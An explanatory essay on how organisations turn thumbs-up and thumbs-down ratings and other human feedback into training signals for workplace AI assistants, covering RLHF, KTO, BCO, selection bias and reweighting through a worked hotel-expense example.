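# Which feedback signals work for training task-focused AI assistants in organisations

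## What a feedback signal is and whose judgement it carries

A task-focused assistant is an AI system that an organisation deploys to do a defined job, either for its own staff or for its customers. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, together with the organisation's own instructions and documents. The software company Salesforce reports that its assistant for employees handled over 300,000 conversations in its first year, on matters such as benefit deadlines and performance reviews. Staff seem to be the usual audience. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build such systems, in which 52% of the deployed systems mainly served employees, 40% served outside customers and the rest served other software.

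A feedback signal is any recorded human reaction to an assistant's output that someone can use to change the assistant. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products separates explicit feedback, which users give on purpose to improve the system, from implicit feedback, which the system gathers from what users do anyway. A thumbs-down is explicit feedback, and asking the same question again in other words is implicit. Organisations depend heavily on human reactions, and 74% of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed relied mainly on people to evaluate them. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, reports that teams would like automated evaluation but fall back on their own intuition, user feedback or experts.

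A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the easiest of these reactions to collect, but it is hard to use. For example, a company's travel policy caps hotel claims at £150 a night, and an employee asks the company's assistant whether they can claim a £180 bill. The assistant correctly answers that they can't without a manager's approval, and the employee clicks thumbs-down.

It is not clear what the company has learned, because the log entry would be the same in several cases. The employee may dislike the cap or have hit the wrong icon, or the answer may have left out how to ask for approval or put the main point after three paragraphs of policy.

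### Where feedback can change an assistant

Whether that click does good or harm depends on how the company uses it. The company could use it to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word comes next. Training would then make answers like this one less likely, and since the answer was correct, the assistant would get worse at its job. A bad change to the weights is also hard to find, because nobody can tell from the numbers which rule has changed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists other drawbacks of changing the weights: the need for training infrastructure, the risk that the model loses abilities it had before, and a new round of evaluation and safety checks after every update.

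Most organisations work on the prompt instead, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. Pan and colleagues found that 70% of deployed systems used off-the-shelf models with prompting, without changing the weights. Teams preferred this because prompts carry over better to a new model and need fewer examples to get right. With prompting, a person typically reads the complaints and decides what they mean. In the hotel case, that person might leave the cap unchanged and add a line telling the assistant to explain how to ask for an exception whenever it refuses a claim.

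Sometimes the fault is in the documents. Many assistants look up the organisation's own pages before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). If the travel policy doesn't name the person who approves exceptions, training won't reliably supply the name, and the fix is to add it to the page.

The remaining place is stored memory, meaning notes from past conversations that the assistant can search later. Tablan and colleagues tested this on simulated bank customers, using an assistant that could already search roughly 700 policy documents and whose weights stayed fixed. After each conversation, the assistant was told whether it had succeeded and wrote itself a short rule in the form "when this happens, do that". With only this feedback, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 10.3%. When it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failed attempt, the rate reached 17.0%. The three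 researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the feedback in their test was always correct, which no organisation can guarantee in real use.

The source of the verdict in that experiment also matters for the hotel claim. A program, not the customer, determined it by comparing the bank's records at the end of the conversation with the records that correct handling would have produced. The assistant therefore learned from a single bit that carried the bank's judgement. If the simulated customers had supplied that bit according to whether they got what they wanted, the assistant would have stored a refused exception in memory as a mistake to avoid.

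### Fine-tuning and reward models

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already write, and it takes two main forms. The simpler one is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. People collect requests paired with good answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that each word of the good answer becomes more probable, given the request and the words before it. It does so by minimising

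$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_t\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the word at position $t$ of the good answer, $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that word. Someone has to write or choose the good answer. A thumbs-down on the hotel reply offers nothing to imitate.

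Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer the model writes. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This takes far more scores than people can give by hand, so a second model, called a reward model, is trained on a limited set of human judgements and scores new answers in people's place.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes the whole sequence for one narrow job, summarising posts from the website Reddit. The researchers first trained a model to imitate summaries that people had written. They then showed people two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. From these choices they trained a reward model to predict the winner, using in effect the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses into scores. Last, they ran reinforcement learning against the reward model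 for a million rounds, each consisting of one summary and one score. The objective in that last step has two parts:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the version trained only to imitate, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without that penalty, the model could produce odd text that the reward model happens to score highly.

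With this method, a model with 1.3 billion weights that had learned from human judgements outperformed one about nine times its size that had only learned to imitate. The results also show how a group's tastes get into a model. The people comparing summaries tended to prefer longer ones, and the trained models drifted to the maximum length allowed, although nobody had decided that summaries should be long. When OpenAI controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred its 6.7-billion-weight model's summaries to human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%, so length explained only a minority of the gain.

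### The user, the organisation and the annotator

It therefore matters a good deal whose reactions go into the pipeline. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the users of a deployed product from trained annotators, who judge answers as a task. Inside an organisation, whoever owns the rules is a third party to consider.

The user has a job to finish. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large Chinese assistant, treats a click on the dislike button as an immediate reaction to an unsatisfactory response, made without deliberation. The £150 cap is the organisation's rule, but a person has to judge on its behalf. For a hotel claim, that is probably someone in the finance team, who may never see the conversation. The annotator has no expenses to claim and works from written instructions.

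These three can judge the same hotel answer carefully and still disagree. The employee marks it down, while finance would mark it up. The annotator's rating depends on what the organisation provided. An annotator given the travel policy would rate the answer as correct, but one given a general instruction to reward helpfulness might mark it down for not explaining how approval works.

Researchers have had to account for this kind of disagreement when labelling feedback. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used an AI model to label users' reactions in 125,528 sessions with coding assistants. For every reaction, the model recorded whether the user approved and, separately, whether the user's judgement was fair. The labelling instructions cover a case almost identical to the hotel example. When an assistant follows its instructions correctly and the user rejects its work,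 the model is told to label the reaction negative and the user's judgement "unreasonable".

Two retail and customer-service benchmarks score the organisation's interest separately from the customer's. *DRIP-R* (2026), which tests assistants on ambiguous retail policies, scores each resolution once for compliance with company policy and again for how many of the customer's goals it met. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 language models through customer-service cases with AI-simulated customers of different temperaments. Self-doubting customers got the outcome that policy required most often, with an average task score of 78.7 out of 100, but had their stated needs met least often, at 37.1. They had asked the assistant to check a doubtful fact against their account or order record, and an assistant can complete the workflow without doing so. A score for correct handling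 can therefore miss something the customer reasonably wanted. Because AI models played the customers and did much of the grading, these results can't establish how often real customers' wishes differ from what real policies require.

An outside judge is not necessarily more reliable than the user. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) had a language model read support conversations at a consumer-goods firm and estimate each customer's satisfaction, then compared the estimates with the customers' own ratings. In 83 of 432 rated chats, the two differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Hong and Potteiger, whose company supplied the scoring platform, read all 83. In 29, the customer gave a high rating even though the problem was still unresolved, because the assistant had passed the matter on properly, for instance with a case number. But in 23, the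 customer was the better judge, because the model had given a high score to a polite, fluent conversation in which the customer's task never got done.

Users' verdicts are generally hard to predict from outside. Hong and colleagues gave 26 language models a set of answers, half of which had drawn a good reaction from users and half a bad one. The best model matched the users' reactions 75.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It correctly identified 89.1% of the answers that had drawn a good reaction, but only 61.5% of those that had drawn a bad one.

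Users also miss some faults in answers, most plausibly when judging an answer takes knowledge they lack. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examines AI advice for people being stalked or harassed through their devices and accounts. Experts sorted the answers into perfect and imperfect, and lay participants rated how confident they would feel following each answer and how difficult it would be to follow. The participants' ratings did not differ significantly between perfect and imperfect answers. Employees may well have the same trouble judging answers about tax treatment or data protection.

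The remaining gap is between annotators and the organisation that pays them. In an earlier summarising project, described in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers asked labellers only to ensure accuracy. The labellers preferred sentences copied whole from the source, which are accurate, so the model learned to copy. For the later Reddit work, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. All of this was meant to get the labellers to apply the researchers' standard. The researchers add that their method can train a model towards a well-defined notion of good behaviour but cannot determine what that notion should be, though for the hotel cap somebody in finance has already done so.

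### Five questions to ask of any signal

The same five questions apply to every kind of feedback, from a click to an expert's written review:

1. How much does it say about what was wrong or right?
2. Which cases does it cover, and which leave no trace?
3. In which direction is it biased?
4. What does it cost, and who pays?
5. Does the person giving it have authority over the norm in question?

The thumbs-down on the hotel answer carries only one bit of information. When Tablan and colleagues' assistant failed and received no correction, it could record only what to avoid, not what it should have done. Users also rarely give ratings. Explicit dislikes appeared in 0.16% of the sessions that Hong and colleagues sampled, and about 6% of the support contacts in Hong and Potteiger's data ended with a rating.

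The direction of the bias seems to change with the setting. By the AI reader's scores, customers who rated their support contact were happier on average than customers overall (3.62 against 2.91 out of five). Among the coding assistant users the Qwen Team studied, 20.0% of reactions were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. The team attributes this to people moving on to their next request when one has gone well.

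The advantage of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is its low cost. It takes the user a second and costs the organisation nothing, whereas annotators have to be paid and experts have other work to do.

Published checklists cover many of the qualities a feedback signal needs, but the two described here leave out whether the person judging has the authority to do so. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) condenses the literature into seven qualities: expressiveness, ease, definiteness, context independence, precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. The Qwen Team uses three: whether a signal is cheap enough to produce at scale, how much of the user's true intent it reflects, and whether it stays reliable once a model trains against it. The Qwen Team also calls users the most faithful judges available, because the intent is theirs. That reasoning works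 for a programmer who wants a script, but not for the expense claim, where the intent behind the rule belongs to the company and the rule constrains the user.

Designers of language models already rank instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's written rules for its models' behaviour, describes a chain of command. When instructions conflict, the platform's take priority, followed by those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. A company that deploys an expenses assistant is in the developer's position, so its cap on claims overrides the employee's wish to claim £180. A thumbs-down has no such ranking, so unless somebody records who clicked and what they were entitled to judge, the employee's annoyance at the cap and a finance officer's finding of an error enter the training data as the same label.

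The employee's reaction is still useful. The manager can approve the £180 and finance can raise the cap. The employee can do neither, but can judge better than anyone in finance whether the answer made clear what to do next.

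## How thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings become training data

To train on the hotel click, the company has to store the employee's request and the assistant's answer together with the rating, recorded as true or false. Some training methods can use that record unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the format, lists thumbs ratings from production traffic as a source, and shows how to run the training in a few dozen lines of code. Star ratings fit the same format if four or five stars count as good and one or two as bad.

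Teams also have to decide how to treat answers that users don't rate. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) gives early figures for Adobe's assistant, which answers business customers' questions about a data platform. Users gave a thumbs-up to 10.7% of interactions, a thumbs-down to 13.1% and no rating to the other 76.2%. A team can leave unrated answers out of the training data or treat the lack of a rating as a judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the second approach at Meta, where every answer without a heart reaction was counted as a 0. This produces plenty of labels, but it gives good answers that nobody rated the same label as bad ones.

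The team can then train a separate model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as a reward when training the assistant, or it can train the assistant directly on the labelled answers.

### Predicting the click

The model that predicts the click is a classifier. It reads a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and produces a number $u(x,y)$, which the logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns into a probability of a thumbs-up. With $s=1$ for a thumbs-up and $s=0$ for a thumbs-down, training minimises the cross-entropy

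$$L = -\left[s \log \sigma(u) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u))\right]$$

Suppose the classifier gives the hotel answer an 80% chance of a thumbs-up and the employee clicks thumbs-down. The loss is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.61. If the classifier had predicted 20%, the loss would have been 0.22. Over many clicks, its output approaches the share of raters who would approve of a similar answer.

The classifier can then serve as the reward model in reinforcement learning. A more cautious use is rejection sampling, in which the assistant writes several answers to a request and learns to imitate the one the classifier scores highest.

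Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tried this on real clicks from Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers for several reactions, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They kept only the thumbs-up and continuation classifiers, and used them to select training examples. Their main reward came from a model trained on annotators' preference comparisons, because the user data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. The result may not carry over to workplace tasks such as asking about expenses, because people chat with these characters for fun. But Meta did not make clicks its main reward even with millions of interactions, which is discouraging for a company with a few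 thousand.

### Training directly on good and bad answers

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do without the classifier. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO starts from a log-ratio reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

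Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The reward $r_\theta$ is zero if both models give the answer the same probability, and about 0.69 if training has doubled that probability. So $r_\theta$ measures how much training has changed the answer's probability, and only the label provides information about the answer's quality.

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two models, which is the average of this log-ratio over answers the current model would write. Computing it exactly would be slow, so KTO pairs each request in a batch with the answer to a different request, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. If the model raises the reward of a good answer by some blunt change that affects its writing generally, $z_0$ rises too and the change gains nothing. The loss is

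$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off as an answer moves away from the reference point. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad answers count, and $\lambda_y$ stands for whichever applies. These weights matter when one rating is much more common than the other. With $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. For Adobe's mix of ratings, with $\lambda_U = 1$, that puts $\lambda_D$ between about 1.2 and 1.8. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad answers more weight where avoiding harm matters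 more than producing good output, which might be the case for tax advice.

### One update, worked through

Imagine the assistant can give only three answers to the hotel question, with the probabilities shown in the first column of figures below. It gives the most likely answer, and the employee clicks thumbs-down.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal, without saying how to get approval | 80% | 74% |
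| False answer: "Yes, you can claim £180" | 15% | 20% |
| Correct refusal, with the steps for getting approval | 5% | 6% |

At the start of training the two copies of the model are identical, so $r_\theta = 0$ and $z_0 = 0$. With $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$, and its slope with respect to $r_\theta$ is $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. Each answer's probability comes from an adjustable score, or logit. Raising the rated answer's logit increases its log-probability at a rate of $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$, while raising the other two logits lowers it at rates of 0.15 and 0.05. A learning rate of 40, chosen to make the effect visible, scales the slope to 1. The update therefore lowers the rated answer's logit by 0.20 and raises the other two by 0.15 and 0.05. Converting the logits back to probabilities gives the last column.

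The rated answer lost roughly six points, and about five of them went to the false answer. The false answer gained more than the better refusal because it started with a higher probability. If the two starting probabilities had been swapped, the same click would have raised the better refusal more.

### The link to preference training

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the assistant itself as the classifier. It replaces the separate classifier's $u$ with $\beta r_\theta$ and minimises the same cross-entropy. The paper also proves a connection with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard way to train on preference comparisons. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$ to the same request, with rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l)$. This loss falls as training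 raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Write $a = \beta r_w$ and $b = -\beta r_l$. Then

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}$$

The logarithm of the left side is the cross-entropy for the two answers labelled separately. The DPO loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(a+b)})$, which leaves out the last two terms and is therefore always smaller. Pushing the cross-entropy down puts a falling ceiling on the DPO loss. To bring the ceiling closer, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) subtracts a shift $\delta$, the midpoint between the average reward of thumbs-up answers and that of thumbs-down answers:

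$$L_{\text{BCO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{up}}\left[\log \sigma(\beta r_\theta - \delta)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{down}}\left[\log \sigma(-(\beta r_\theta - \delta))\right]$$

The guarantee is weaker for real clicks. Jung and colleagues state it for a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request. In a click log, a disliked answer about hotels may have no liked answer to the same request, only liked answers about pensions or parking. The bound still holds mathematically, but it then applies to a preference between a hotel answer and a pension answer, which no user expressed.

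BCO and KTO also treat surprising labels differently. Leaving aside $z_0$ and $\delta$, KTO scales each update by $\sigma(\beta r_\theta)\,\sigma(-\beta r_\theta)$, which shrinks as the reward moves away from zero in either direction. For a thumbs-up, BCO scales it by $\sigma(-\beta r_\theta)$ alone, so an answer that training has made less likely still gets a large upward update. Jung and colleagues consider KTO's scaling a flaw because it neglects some of the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a benefit, since a label that clashes badly with the rest may be wrong, though they concede that KTO may also skip examples that are hard but necessary. For clicks like the hotel one, KTO's scaling seems the better choice, but it gives little protection early in training. Every $r_\theta$ starts at zero, so a mistaken thumbs-down gets the same weight as a fair one until other examples have changed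 the model.

### How well binary labels work, and where the labels came from

Experiments strongly support training on binary labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair in their preference data into one good and one bad answer, then trained models of 1 to 30 billion weights. KTO, which learns from the separate labels, matched or beat DPO, which learns from the pairs, at every size. Among models that had not first been trained to imitate example answers, KTO beat DPO at all three sizes of Meta's Llama tested, and the gap was significant at 7 and 30 billion weights. The two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia models. In another test, switching from DPO to KTO raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0 to 53.5.

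The split pairs might still have helped KTO, so the researchers broke them up by discarding 90% of the good answers, leaving one for every ten bad ones. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still beat its DPO counterpart. They also kept only one answer per request from a public dataset, which cut the training data by 72%. That KTO model won 63.1% of comparisons against the dataset's own target answers, compared with 60.0% for the DPO model. The error margins overlap, so it is safer to conclude that KTO did no worse than DPO, which is still impressive with so much less data.

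Jung and colleagues found that BCO performed about as well as DPO on two datasets of pairs and better on a third, HelpSteer2, with all four models they tried. In HelpSteer2, annotators score answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Jung and colleagues counted a 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. BCO may have done better there because a binary label shows whether an answer meets a fixed standard, while a comparison shows only which answer is better. If two answers score 3 and 2, DPO trains the model to favour the one that scored 3, while BCO treats both as bad. KTO did less well than BCO in these tests, but Jung and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate no more than a tenth of the one Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, so it is still unclear which of the two is better.

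Contextual AI, the company where part of the KTO team worked, also points out that businesses already have large amounts of single-outcome data, such as whether a customer interaction ended in a sale. If the labels are sound, one good-or-bad label per answer can train a model about as well as comparisons between answers do.

KTO's labels came from preference datasets, including one with synthetic judgements that was used for the mathematics result, and BCO's came from pairs or annotators' scores. None came from people rating answers while they worked. Splitting pairs also gives every request one good and one bad answer, so the request alone can't predict the label. Real clicks aren't balanced this way. Questions about the hotel cap may get a thumbs-down whatever the assistant replies, and training would then make all its usual replies to them less likely, including the good ones. Keeping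 one answer per request doesn't fully remove the advantage of paired data, because the remaining label still depends on how that answer compared with an alternative. Jung and colleagues name the lack of benchmarks with real binary ratings as their main limitation, and Ethayarajh and colleagues call for tests in real deployments.

Later work has filled only part of the gap. *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) tried KTO with good and bad answers held by different organisations, where DPO can't run, but again made the labels by splitting pairs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) ran KTO on approval and disapproval from real chat logs, but this feedback was written in words. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trained on real users' dissatisfaction, but sampled the good answers during training because explicit satisfaction is scarce. Its 14-billion-weight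 models beat OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on WildBench, a test built from real user requests. Nie and colleagues used real thumbs, but for social chat. None of these four studies trains a workplace assistant on its own users' thumbs and compares the result with preference training for the same job.

### What one click leaves out

How much a yes-or-no label can tell a model depends on how predictable it is. If a share $p$ of answers gets the click, the average information per answer, in bits, is at most

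$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

*bits per sample*, an essay on the efficiency of reinforcement learning, uses binary entropy to measure the information in a pass-or-fail reward. The maximum is one bit, when both outcomes are equally likely ($p = 0.5$). At $p = 0.001$, roughly the rate of heart reactions in Han and colleagues' data, it is about 0.011 bits, because nearly every answer predictably gets no reaction. A million answers at that rate yield at most about 11,400 bits, less than 1.5 kilobytes. Teams often repeat the rare clicks in the training set to balance it, but the copies add no information.

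Text to imitate carries far more information than a rating. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model can gain at most 16 bits from each token (a word or part of one) early in training, and a few bits once training is well under way. A rewritten hotel answer of 100 tokens could therefore carry a couple of hundred bits. *bits per sample* makes the fair point that the few bits in a reward concern the task itself, whereas most internet text relates to it only indirectly. This is true of a thumbs-down only to the extent that the click is about the task.

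Each rating also applies to the whole answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so KTO and BCO apply the same multiplier to every token. The thumbs-down therefore pushes down the probability of "£150" as well as that of the sentence that annoyed the employee. With enough ratings this partly corrects itself, because "£150" will also appear in liked answers and the effects will roughly cancel. Longer outputs need more ratings for this to happen. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a single reward may have to cover hundreds of thousands of tokens, which could be the case for an assistant that works through many steps before replying.

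The fault behind a thumbs-down is often outside the model that writes the answer. Adobe's assistant is a pipeline of several models and data sources, and Maharaj and colleagues report that they cannot tell from a thumbs-down on the final answer which component to improve. In their sample error report, which uses illustrative figures, 53.4% of errors come from invented content, 21.6% from questions outside the assistant's scope, 13.6% from retrieving the wrong documents, and most of the rest from bad citations or other model errors. Each type needs a different repair. The team added a classifier to turn away out-of-scope questions, but it also rejected some legitimate ones, so they let users override it. Engineers who knew the system worked out these repairs by reading the failures. Fine-tuning the writing model on the same ratings would not have changed the classifier.

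Someone who sees only the log can't assume that the answer about the cap was right, so to them the hotel click could mean any of the following.

| What lies behind the thumbs-down | What would fix it | What training on the click does |
|---|---|---|
| The employee thinks £150 is too low | Finance reviews the cap | Makes a correct refusal less likely |
| The employee hit the wrong icon | Discard the rating | Makes a correct refusal less likely |
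| The answer left out how to get approval | Add an instruction to the prompt | Pushes down the correct cap along with the omission |
| The main point came after three paragraphs | Ask for the conclusion first | Pushes down the content as well as the order |
| The search found last year's policy, and the cap is now £200 | Remove the old page | Makes the model less likely to follow the page it retrieves |
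| The policy page doesn't name the approver | Add the name to the page | Leaves the name missing |

The outdated policy is the most worrying case. The writing model accurately reported what the page said, as it should, and the update makes it less likely to do so again. Even a perfect training method would have this effect, because the record contains only the request, the answer and a "false", not the page. Storing the retrieved pages with each rating would at least let a person check the answer against them. Maharaj and colleagues also suggest showing users the steps behind an answer, so that they can rate a step and the team can trace the complaint to a component. A short comment from the employee would also help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that answers revised with the user's feedback fixed the problem more often than answers revised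 without it.

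## Who rates, and why

The ratings in a company's log come only from people who chose to click, and those people may be few. At Adobe, an average of 76% of interactions went unrated across ten client organisations using the same assistant. Maharaj and colleagues report that users at one client rated 39% of their interactions, users at another rated under 8%, and users at two clients never gave a rating. Among the clients with ratings, the positive share ranged from 11% to 68%. Staff at the client with 11% may have asked harder questions, or they may have clicked only when something annoyed them.

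About 30% of the feedback came from one user. Across all clients, 45% of ratings were positive. Among everyone else's ratings, the positive share could be anywhere from 21%, if that user always clicked thumbs-up, to 64%, if they always clicked thumbs-down. Training on the raw clicks would give one person's habits almost a third of the influence. Capping the number of ratings that count from each user would fix that, but it wouldn't help with the two silent clients.

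Users also missed many errors. An early version of the assistant had an error rate above 50%, but in surveys and regular feedback sessions users did not seem to think it was that high. Maharaj and colleagues concluded that people tolerate some kinds of error much better than others. If the assistant misunderstands a question, users can rephrase it and try again, as they do with a search engine. The team worried most about answers that look right but are wrong, such as an invented explanation or a figure that the user can't easily check. In the hotel case, an employee who is wrongly told they can claim £180 will probably be pleased with the answer until finance rejects the claim. Most errors of this kind would not show up in the ratings even if every user rated every answer.

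### Why people rate, and why they don't

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, in May 2023. It found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had rated whether a regenerated answer was better than the first, and 29% had written a comment. These shares are much higher than among users in general, because the researchers recruited partly on forums for AI enthusiasts and screened other recruits with a question about giving feedback. The respondents were also mostly young, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT.

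The survey is more useful for showing why people don't give feedback. Of the 78 respondents who explained why they had given none, 27 didn't know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest and 7 weren't sure how. Another 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied and thought feedback wouldn't lead to improvements. Most of these people therefore gave no feedback for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers, and nearly all of those whose silence did reflect an opinion of the answers were satisfied.

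Cooper and Zafiroglu asked only the 152 people who had written comments why they gave feedback. The most common motive was to contribute to AI development, well ahead of commenting on a particular use, reporting a bug or suggesting a feature. Social and ethical concerns came last of the listed motives. These people were volunteering to help, which may not be true of someone who clicks once and goes back to work. Only 17 of the 152 had heard back from OpenAI. Daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to use the thumbs, although the association was weak.

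The design of the feedback tool also affects who clicks and what they mean by it. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular consumer products with generative AI features, including eBay's, and found feedback tools in 32 of them. Nearly all the tools asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback, or they asked for it in less detail, so the design skews ratings towards the negative. Some products asked for both on their websites but only for negative feedback on phones.

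The team then watched 13 eBay users try a prototype tool. Even when the screen showed a single generated item, users disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the whole feature. They disagreed even more when an answer combined text with recommended listings. An employee looking at the hotel answer could be just as unsure whether to rate the answer or the assistant. Some participants with more serious problems, such as harmful content or a technical fault, skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report the problem or contact customer support. If employees do the same, the ratings log may miss the worst failures.

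Most of the 32 products gave no indication of what would happen to feedback or who would see it, and some participants doubted that anyone would read theirs. Frik and colleagues still recommend thumbs as the main way to give feedback, because users found the alternatives harder. For example, one participant thought a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". They suggest adding a label that names what the user is rating, optional reasons to tick and a separate way to report serious problems.

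### How selection distorts the score

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 80% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. The company receives 16 thumbs-up from the 800 satisfied users and 20 thumbs-down from the 200 dissatisfied ones. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the answers satisfied the user. More traffic doesn't correct this gap, since a million answers would give the same 44%.

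To correct the figure, the company needs to know how much more likely a dissatisfied user is to rate than a satisfied one. Call this ratio $k$. If $q$ is the positive share of the ratings and $p$ is the true share of satisfied users, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

In the example $k = 5$ and $q/(1-q) = 16/20 = 0.8$. The true odds are therefore 4 to 1, which is 80%. But the log shows only $q$, and very different situations could have produced it:

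| Users who are satisfied | Chance that a satisfied user rates | Chance that a dissatisfied user rates | Ratings from 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 16 up, 20 down |
| 44% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 16 up, 20 down |
| 29% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 16 up, 20 down |

In Hong and Potteiger's study of support customers, those who left ratings were happier on average than customers overall. A company therefore can't rule out the last row by assuming that unhappy people rate more. It has to get the ratio from its own users.

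For training, the average matters less than how answers compare with each other. Selection shifts a click classifier's learned score $u$ by $-\ln k$. If $k$ is the same for every answer, all scores shift equally and the ranking stays the same. If $k$ differs between answers, the ranking can change. For example, a clear refusal might satisfy 60% of employees, but those it annoys might be ten times as likely to rate it as those it satisfies. A vague reply might satisfy only 50%, but annoy the rest only mildly, so that the ratio is two. The clear refusal would then get 13% positive ratings and the vague reply 33%. A model trained on these clicks would learn to be vague about the hotel cap, even though the clear answer satisfied more employees.

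### Reweighting and its limits

The standard statistical remedy is to give each rating a weight equal to one divided by the probability that the user would rate (inverse probability weighting). If people in some situation rate one answer in fifty, each of their ratings stands for fifty answers. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the user rated answer $i$ and 0 if not, let $S_i$ be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and let $e(X_i)$ be the probability of a rating given facts $X_i$ that the company can see, such as the user's department. The estimated share of satisfied users over $N$ answers is

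$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i S_i}{e(X_i)}$$

Weighting works well when observable facts, such as department, explain who rates. Suppose sales and engineering each ask 500 questions. Sales staff are satisfied with half of their answers and rate 10% of them, which gives 25 thumbs-up and 25 thumbs-down. Engineers are satisfied with 90% and rate 2%, which gives 9 thumbs-up and 1 thumbs-down. The raw ratings are 57% positive. With weighting, each sales rating counts as 10 answers and each engineering rating as 50, so the thumbs-up represent 250 and 450 answers. That is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, which is the correct satisfaction rate.

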